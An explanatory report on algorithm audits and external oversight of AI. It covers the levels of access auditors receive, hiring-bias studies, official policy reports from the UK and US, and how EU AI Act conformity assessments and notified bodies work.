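# Algorithm audits and external oversight of AI: what policy endorses, what the EU AI Act requires, and what access auditors get

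## What is an algorithm audit, and what can an auditor be allowed to see?

An algorithm audit, or AI audit, is a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, that compares it with stated criteria and reports the findings. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own claims about its product. Companies audit their own systems or hire others to do it, and sometimes a journalist or university team audits a system without asking the company. Regulators and official reports increasingly favour audits by outsiders, and some legislators have written them into law. How much such an audit can establish depends largely on who carries it out and what they are allowed to see.

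Other industries have long had audits of this kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of American cars. One federal agency checks them against safety rules, another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish, and outside testers check manufacturers' marketing claims. Anyone can buy a car and take it apart, but a commercial AI system usually runs on its owner's computers, so outsiders see only its outputs.

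Suppose a company sells a tool that reads and scores job applications, and someone suspects it of marking down women. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building such a tool since 2014, that it gave applicants one to five stars, and that the company's own specialists discovered the bias. An outsider with the same suspicion could not have tested it, because outsiders had no way to submit CVs to the experimental tool.

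### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments, certificates and inspections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit can draw on both, but it also needs a standard to judge by and a qualified person who takes responsibility for the judgement. For example, measuring the average score that the CV tool gives to women is an evaluation, and confirming the seller's statement that it tested the tool for bias last spring is a verification. The work becomes an audit when someone compares the results with a rule on discrimination and reports whether the tool meets it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an effective external audit to reach an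 outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit. It covers what may happen to applicants if an employer adopts the tool, and what trade-offs the employer would be making, even where no rule yet sets a standard the tool must meet. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes these assessments as more open-ended than audits and notes that the organisation being assessed usually carries them out itself.

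Certification means issuing a certificate or mark after a successful check. An audit can lead to a certificate, as with fair trade labels, which sellers earn by undergoing regular audits. EU product law uses the term "conformity assessment" for the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. Sometimes the manufacturer carries out that procedure alone.

A regulator's inspector may have public powers to demand records or enter premises and to penalise a refusal, whereas a private auditor depends on a contract or on a law that makes the company cooperate. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They found that public inspections more often begin with a complaint or a sign of risk than with a universal schedule, because authorities have limited staff. Every system they surveyed also included some way to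 access confidential information, which outsiders examining AI have struggled to get. Audits and inspections can overlap, however. For example, Raji and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before sale as a third-party audit.

### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine the system. They can usually see far more than anyone else, but outside stakeholders and the public do not regard their findings as independent, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes. In a commissioned external audit, the company hires an outside firm, and the two agree on what the firm will examine. In an uninvited external audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners work without the company's help, and often without its knowledge. For example, a university group might send invented CVs to a recruitment site.

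Uninvited audits can find things that official testers miss. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a well-known audit which showed that automated facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition had until then failed to measure such differences.

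Definitions of "external" and "third-party" auditors conflict. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if the company does not. For Raji and colleagues, a hired consultant may not count as external oversight, because the company pays for the work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies the same consultant's work as a "second-party" audit, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats contractors without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest as internal. A law that calls for a "third-party audit" may therefore require much less independence than a reader assumes. It is simplest to define an external, or third-party, audit broadly as one by a body that neither built nor uses the system, and then to ask separately who chose that body and who paid it. "External oversight" is broader still and covers any scrutiny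 from outside the company, whether by auditors, certifiers, public authorities or researchers.

### The AI Act and its "human oversight"

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and regulates AI according to risk. It bans certain practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools and AI in medical devices, and imposes transparency duties on some other systems. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament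 and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

One of those duties, in Article 14, is confusingly called "human oversight". It requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that those people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. With the CV tool, the overseer would typically be a recruiter working for the employer, who can see that the software has ranked an applicant low and can put her back on the list. The employer and the seller could therefore meet Article 14 in full without any outsider examining the tool. Under the amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the duty applies from 2 December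 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out terms that much of the later literature uses. Black-box, grey-box and white-box access describe how much of the model itself the auditor can see. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documents, code, training data, details of how customers use it, and the developer's own test results. This access is independent of access to the model itself, so an auditor might receive full training records but no means of running the model, or the reverse.

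With **black-box access**, the auditor gets an account or a programming interface, sends inputs and reads the outputs. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. An obvious test of the CV tool is to submit the same CV twice, changing only the name. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues did this with language models in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). They tested 60 CVs, each for two jobs and with 12 male and 12 female first names, on five models under three conditions, for a total of 43,200 queries. In the basic condition, CVs with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. An auditor looking only for a penalty against women would have missed this bias. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing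 the names eliminated nearly all of the effect.

This test shows whether the tool treats two identical applicants differently, which no brochure or policy document could have shown, but the result holds only for the conditions the auditor thought to try. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias appeared to work in simple tests. When they added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring women over men and Black over White candidates. To test the tool fairly, an auditor therefore needs to know how the employer has set it up, and queries alone may not reveal that.

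**Applicant data.** Records of real applicants and their scores are a form of outside-the-box access. They show how the women who actually applied fared, which invented CVs cannot show. New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on this kind of evidence. Auditors under the law calculate, among other things, an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selected 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women would be 30/40, or 0.75.

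Such data can also expose a pattern that a name-swapping test would miss. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* reports that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and disadvantaged graduates of certain women's colleges. An auditor with the real CVs and scores could notice this, but one who changed only first names would have no reason to. Applicant data also has gaps. The New York rules forbid auditors to guess an applicant's sex, so people who left the box blank are excluded from that part of the calculation. A ratio of 0.75 also does not show why women got through at a lower rate. The tool may have penalised them, or the men who applied may have had more of the experience the job required.

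With **grey-box access**, the auditor also receives some of the model's internal numbers, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Suppose the CV tool answers only "interview" or "reject", and it rejects both Anna's application and an otherwise identical one from Adam. The answers are the same, but the probabilities might show that Adam had a 48% chance of an interview and Anna 30%, so a slightly stronger CV would have got him an interview but not her. If a model's answers vary between runs, an auditor could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that seeing the probabilities gives the estimate directly. Repeating the question doesn't help if the seller has set the tool to always return its most likely answer.

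With **white-box access**, the auditor can work with the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular CV) and its gradients (how the result would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further). The auditor does not have to take a copy of the model to do this. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms on the developer's premises, and "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's programs run on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

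Access to a model's internals also lets an auditor test what causes its decisions. Karvonen and Marks ran text about men and text about women through openly available models, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference, scaled by how much the activations normally vary. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to gender. They then shifted each new activation along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so that its position no longer distinguished them. They did the same for race. The gaps in interview rates fell, typically to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. This is good evidence that the gender and race signals were driving the decisions, and it could not have been obtained through queries. The models' own explanations were no substitute, because they sounded neutral even when the choices were biased.

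**Training records** are also a form of outside-the-box access, and they can help show where a fault came from and who knew about it. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), drawing on the Reuters story, traces the bias to ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and says that the problem came to light in 2015. An auditor could not learn that date from the finished model. Much of US law also considers intent when assigning blame, and intent cannot be determined from the model alone. However, Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can yield many different models, so an auditor who reads the records but never runs the tool cannot say how it treats women today.

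Researchers define these levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. A published claim of "white-box" access therefore means little without a list of what the auditor received. Researchers also disagree about whether queries alone can support a serious audit. Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum an audit needs, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous one.

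### Time, computing power, staff and the right to publish

An auditor with generous access can still run out of time. Charnock and colleagues count the length of an evaluation as part of access, and judge that outside testers given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run tests that failed. Query limits have a similar effect. If the seller of the CV tool allowed 1,000 queries a day, an experiment the size of the Japanese one would take more than six weeks.

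White-box work also needs machines powerful enough to run the model, and often an engineer who can explain how to operate it. Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the documents. If a document records that the developers tested for bias in March, for example, the people who were there can say whether anyone proposed a fix and, if the company rejected it, why.

Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers mostly share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts, and that the developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts that followed as an example of what can happen when the audited company controls publication. If only the seller of a CV-screening tool may release the audit report,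 the report does little to help an applicant who suspects the tool marked her down.

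## How did regulators and official reports come to support audits?

Journalists and academics showed what outside audits could find before governments took much interest in them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white people as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black people.

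Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that the tool was biased. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, noted that Northpointe was using a different definition of fairness from ProPublica's, and that many such definitions are mutually exclusive. Northpointe tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Suppose that 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, and 20% of those labelled low risk, whatever their race. If the tool labels 50 of 100 Black defendants high risk, it wrongly labels 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend, or 33%. If it labels 25 of 100 white defendants high risk, it wrongly labels 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 14%. The tool passes Northpointe's test but fails ProPublica's, so an auditor must choose a criterion before reporting a verdict.

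*Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of facial analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, followed in 2018. It used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from six countries to test three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

ProPublica worked from public records, and Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so neither team saw how the systems worked internally. The DRCF cited an estimate of 62 academic audits in English, and most researchers who audit algorithms likewise work without the company's data or code. The work could also be risky. Researchers at New York University who studied political disinformation on Facebook received legal threats in 2020 and lost their accounts in 2021.

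Public authorities could go further than outsiders by inspecting algorithms directly. Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago's algorithms and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. An outsider could have noticed that the top result was not the cheapest, but would have struggled to prove why.

### What the official documents recommended

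The DRCF brings together the UK regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. In 2022 it published a discussion paper, which the regulators said did not represent their policy. They had interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops, where people in the audit business worried about a "wild west" that anyone could enter without proof of quality. The paper described three types of audit: governance audits of policies and paperwork, empirical audits of inputs and outputs, and technical audits of data, code and methods.

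They then put six ideas out to consultation, each framed as something for which "there may be a role". Regulators might:

- explain how outside audits could help a company demonstrate compliance;
- issue guidance on how to conduct them;
- help turn legal requirements into testable criteria;
- set up ways for auditors and the public to share findings with regulators;
- accredit auditors;
- offer more "sandboxes", or controlled environments for testing systems.

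The paper's summary also suggested that regulators might ensure auditors have a right to sufficient access, but none of the six ideas included that right. Regulators were better placed than auditors to get access. The competition authority, for example, could already demand data and code from businesses.

The DRCF received 31 responses, most of them supportive. It then held workshops where the four regulators compared their audit methods, and studied how third-party audits could complement regulation. In September 2023, the DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* still described work on the third-party audit market as planned.

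In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, by Goodman and NTIA staff (2024), counts more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations. Nearly half of the individuals wrote about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, so the total is a poor measure of demand for audits.

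NTIA went further than the DRCF. Its *Recommendations* (2024) advised federal agencies to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", using existing powers or new ones. It added that compulsory audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible and that some requirements might have to wait. Alan Davidson, then head of the agency, was firmer with reporters. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he argued that the government should require audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect people's physical safety or health.

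NTIA also gave a fuller account of access than most later documents. Its *Requisites for AI Accountability* records that commenters named the lack of access to system components as one of the chief barriers to accountability. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA reasoned that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, but commenters thought that assessing the misuse of advanced models could require much more. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, wanted auditors to have the same access as someone who had stolen the model. It also cited the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. NTIA recommended that the government support "appropriate access", subject to protections for privacy,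 security and intellectual property, but it did not propose a specific right for auditors.

Little of this became federal policy. NTIA had presented its recommendations as a follow-up to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, Senator John Hickenlooper introduced a bill (US Senate, 2025) to develop voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance of AI systems.

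California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics and policy experts completed in June 2025. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. The group favoured third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections and public disclosure to make developers more transparent. It took no position on particular bills, but called for a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. This protection stops a company from suing or banning testers, but does not oblige it to hand anything over.

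The British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. "Assurance" covers audits, testing and certification. Ministers chose to build a voluntary market, with an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to work on a code of ethics and professional standards. They acknowledged that assurance firms struggle to get information about the systems they assess, but deferred the details of what information the firms need.

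A British toolkit for managing the risks of AI in the public sector followed in 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, report that it advises testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logging that makes a system auditable. That wording might allow testers from another department of the same organisation, and Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit does not specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log can prove.

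The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews scientific evidence and by design makes no policy recommendations. The first edition, published in January 2025, stated that evaluators needed more direct access to models, training data and companies' internal tests than they were getting, and that developers had little incentive to provide it.

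| Document | Recommended or demanded? | Audits of whom? | By whom? | What may the auditor see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCF, 2022 | Neither; ideas for consultation | Organisations that build or use algorithms | Outside auditors, perhaps accredited, alongside regulators | No list; a right of access only as a possibility |
| NTIA, 2024 | Recommended, with compulsion for some systems | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Independent evaluators, perhaps certified | Documents, data, code and models as possible needs; no specific right |
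| California report, 2025 | Encouraged | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators and researchers | No list; legal protection for good-faith testing |
| UK roadmap, 2025 | Encouraged, through a voluntary market | Companies that build or use AI | Third-party assurance firms | Left to further work |
| UK public-sector toolkit, 2026 | Independent testing advised | Public-sector AI projects | People outside the project team | Logs, with no stated standard of proof |
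| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Neither; a review of evidence | Not applicable | Not applicable | No entitlement proposed |

Support for outside scrutiny is therefore broad, but only NTIA called for it to be compulsory. The DRCF, NTIA and the British government all identified access as a problem. None of them specified which auditor should receive which materials, or what should happen if a company refuses. Reports cannot create such rights, but they could have recommended them in detail.

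Access also depends on who owns the equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the computers, models and test tools that evaluators need are controlled by the companies being evaluated or by institutions in a few wealthy countries. The paper examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the paper found no record of it running a model. Because the study relied on documents, it could not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

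### Why officials wanted outside audits

The DRCF argued for audits mainly on the grounds that a system's developer knows more about it than the business that buys it, and that business knows more than its customers or its regulator. An employer using a CV-scoring tool may not know how the seller tested it, and a rejected applicant knows even less. An auditor with the right skills can examine the tool and tell the others what they need to know. The DRCF recognised that a government could instead approve systems before sale or require companies to disclose more.

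Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure has limits because many details about the safety and security of frontier models are legitimately confidential, and the public would need experts to interpret them anyway. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. This argument for audits works only if the auditor receives that material, so it equally supports a right of access.

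A second argument for audits is that companies may judge their own work too kindly. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA accepted that companies' internal methods were more mature than those of outsiders. It still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, both for this reason and because companies often keep the results private. BSA, a software industry group, warned that companies would look less thoroughly for faults if they had to publish every internal assessment. If that is right, there is a case for keeping candid internal reviews confidential and having an outsider check them.

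Officials also hoped that audits would build public trust. The DRCF gave the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to check the age of people buying restricted goods. Its managers need to know that the system is accurate and lawful. Customers want to know that it will treat them fairly, and are more likely to believe a third party than the supermarket. But people can keep trusting a certificate after it is out of date. The DRCF pointed out that some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which earlier test results may no longer hold.

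### The objections to compulsory audits

Many who commented on NTIA's inquiry accepted that audits could be useful but opposed a mandate, for reasons set out in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel chiefs, argued against any requirement for hiring tools at that time because there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias. The COMPAS dispute shows that this objection was serious. In the DRCF's view, an audit without agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance.

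NTIA replied that auditors could work while standards were still developing if they disclosed their methods for others to check. Disclosure would show readers which definition of fairness an auditor had used, though it would not settle which one the law should prefer. Some respondents to the DRCF feared that companies would learn to game agreed criteria, for instance by adjusting which data they gave the auditor.

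Mandates also need enough competent auditors. TechNet, a technology industry group, called compulsory third-party audits premature. NTIA partly agreed, so it allowed for delay, but it expected a legal requirement to make the profession grow faster. Supporters added that few companies would pay for an audit unless a law or a customer required one. Almost two years later, Brundage and colleagues still listed increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges for frontier AI. The shortage has therefore persisted, but Congress has not passed a general mandate that would test NTIA's prediction.

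The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that businesses would have to hire auditors and lawyers instead of developers and engineers. She also argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, countered that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both can be right, because a sum that is trivial for the developer of a frontier model could ruin a small seller of hiring software. NTIA suggested ways to reduce costs, including shared standards, help with compliance, and audits that build on a company's internal checks. Another commenter proposed tiers, with lighter audits for some companies.

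Respondents to the DRCF worried about leaks of commercially sensitive information, and NTIA agreed that outside access could expose trade secrets and personal data and weaken controls against misuse. The DRCF also heard complaints that companies use "trade secrets" as an excuse to keep auditors out. It suggested giving different people different levels of access, and requiring auditors to keep the data they inspect confidential, but not the rest of the audit.

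NTIA's commenters proposed "structured transparency", in which an auditor can run specific queries on the data without receiving all of it. With a CV-screening tool, the auditor could request the selection rates for men and women and receive two percentages without opening any applicant's file. This protects applicants well, but an auditor limited to prepared questions may miss a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the tool giving lower scores to CVs that contain the word "women's".

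AI developers disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough on matters such as testing before release, while Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Some critics opposed relying on audits because they wanted stronger regulation. Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, three American advocacy groups, argued that frameworks built mainly on auditing hand key parts of regulation to industry, strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They particularly criticized audits by a company's own staff or contractors. The DRCF acknowledged that delegated oversight is weaker than direct regulation, though it could cover more systems than regulators have the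 staff to examine. Both the DRCF and NTIA concluded that private audits should supplement inspections by public authorities.

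## Does the EU AI Act require an outside audit of high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act requires an outside audit of some high-risk systems, but not of most standalone software. Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before its provider, the company that markets it under its own name, may sell it or put it into use. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The provider of a CV-screening tool does its own. Many medical devices and some biometric systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has vetted and approved. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, guidance from a German regulator, explains that only approved bodies may do this work under the Act. Notified bodies are external auditors in the broad sense, although the provider usually chooses and pays them.

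### Standalone systems and internal control

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which standalone AI systems can be high-risk. Only systems in the first area, biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body, as the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke shows.

| Area in Annex III | Example | Who carries out the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the official standards |
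| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety software for a power grid | The provider |
| 3. Education | Exam marking | The provider |
| 4. Employment | CV screening | The provider |
| 5. Essential services | Credit scoring | The provider |
| 6. Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence | The provider |
| 7. Migration and border control | Examining visa applications | The provider |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Legal research for judges | The provider |

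In areas 2 to 8, the provider follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements. It then uses its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark found on many products sold in Europe.

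The seller of the CV tool would therefore run its own bias tests, decide whether the results were good enough and sign the declaration. It could pay an outside auditor to help, but the Act does not require this.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, point out that a provider needs verifiable evidence whether it assesses its own system (internal control) or goes to a notified body. They sorted the Act's duties into eleven requirements and matched each with practical checks. For robustness, these include stress tests, deliberate attacks on the system and monitoring for changes in the incoming data. But many of the duties depend on context, so under internal control the provider has to decide which tests its system needs and what counts as passing.

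The provider also makes the first decision about whether its system is high-risk. A system in one of the eight Annex III areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a tool that scores applicants would not, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

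A high-risk system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. However, if a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A CV-screening tool that learns from recruiters' choices could therefore start ranking applicants quite differently without a new assessment, if the change stays within what the provider described in advance.

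### Biometric systems and the official standards

The biometric area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features or infer their emotions. Legislators made it the only exception to self-assessment among standalone systems, but gave no separate reason in recital 125 of the preamble, which explains the rule. Elsewhere in the preamble, they warned that errors in remote identification can lead to discrimination, a concern supported by the earlier *Gender Shades* audit of facial analysis.

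The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's procedure. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can demand further tests, or run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's, and in some circumstances it can examine the training data and the model. If the AI system passes, the body issues a certificate, which for Annex III systems lasts up to four years before a reassessment is needed. Unlike internal control, this procedure also requires periodic audits, in which the body checks that the provider still follows its own procedures.

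A biometric provider can avoid an outside audit by applying harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same effect.

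Suppose a company sells software that estimates shoppers' moods from their faces. (The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.) The company may choose between internal control and a notified body if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it has applied them in full. It must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications, or it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body need only assess the restricted part.

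The company can normally pick any notified body. If it is selling the system to police, immigration or asylum authorities, or to an EU institution, the role goes to a market surveillance authority, a public authority that enforces the rules on products already on sale.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, added another exception. Under the new Article 75(1e), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems before they go on sale. The provider applies to the Commission, which must delegate the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment if the body performs badly.

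This arrangement covers systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It applies only where Article 43 already requires a third-party assessment. The Omnibus left most AI in regulated products outside the AI Office's remit, so the new rule mainly concerns biometric systems. If a chatbot developer built a CV-screening tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would still assess it without a third party.

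### AI in products that already have safety rules

Lifts, toys and medical devices had their own EU safety laws long before the AI Act. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

If EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess software that examines scans for tumours, that body also checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirmed that the Omnibus left this integrated approach in place. The resulting certificate lasts up to five years. The same procedure applies when a medical device also falls under Annex III, for example because it recognises emotions.

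The second condition leaves gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the procedures in all these product laws in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They found that custom-made medical devices mostly do not need third-party assessment, even when medical law puts them in a high-risk class. AI in a device that needs no such assessment is not high-risk under this part of the AI Act, so its provider also avoids the Act's high-risk requirements. Their example is custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component but did not close this gap.

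The Omnibus did fix another problem that Jacobs and colleagues identified. Some product laws let a notified body examine the product without examining the company's quality management system. This may work for a lift component, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection cannot show whether an AI system complies if its behaviour changes over time or is hard to predict. How the company monitors the system and responds to faults also matters. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have added a check of the quality management system, but removed the AI Act's own rules on examining technical documentation and testing the system. Under some product laws, a company could then have passed the assessment on its quality management system alone. The final version of Article 43(3) requires checks of both the quality management system and the AI system itself.

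Manufacturers can still avoid a notified body under some of these laws. The rules for toys and certain boats, for example, allow manufacturers to assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus confirmed that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself remove this option.

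The Omnibus also moved machinery to the list of products, including vehicles and aircraft, to which the AI Act's assessment rules do not directly apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Some outside assessment will remain, because the EU's 2023 machinery regulation already requires it for safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

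### The new dates

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said they changed the dates mainly because the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late.

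The Act treats systems already on the market more leniently. If a CV tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027 and its seller makes no significant design changes afterwards, the high-risk requirements do not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool that nobody, including its seller, has ever assessed under the Act.

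### Standards and notified bodies at the end of 2026

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. The seller of an emotion-recognition system could not avoid a notified body by following that standard alone, because Article 43 refers to standards for the system itself, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

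There may also be no notified bodies available. Commenting on the political agreement behind the Omnibus, Team-NB said that organisations could not begin the designation process until the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no bodies would be designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026. Each country also needs a notifying authority to approve these bodies. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both this authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

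Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can start sooner, because the Omnibus lets them assess AI under their existing approvals if they have shown certain competences. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble to the Omnibus describes this as a power lasting 18 months from July 2026. If the power lapses then, bodies still waiting for designation would lose it about six months before the requirements for products begin.

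Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, had already reported Team-NB's fear that a shortage of notified bodies would hinder the Act. The association still expects bottlenecks despite the postponement. Its members are paid for such assessments and have an interest in quick approval, but they have also been through a similar process under the medical device laws.

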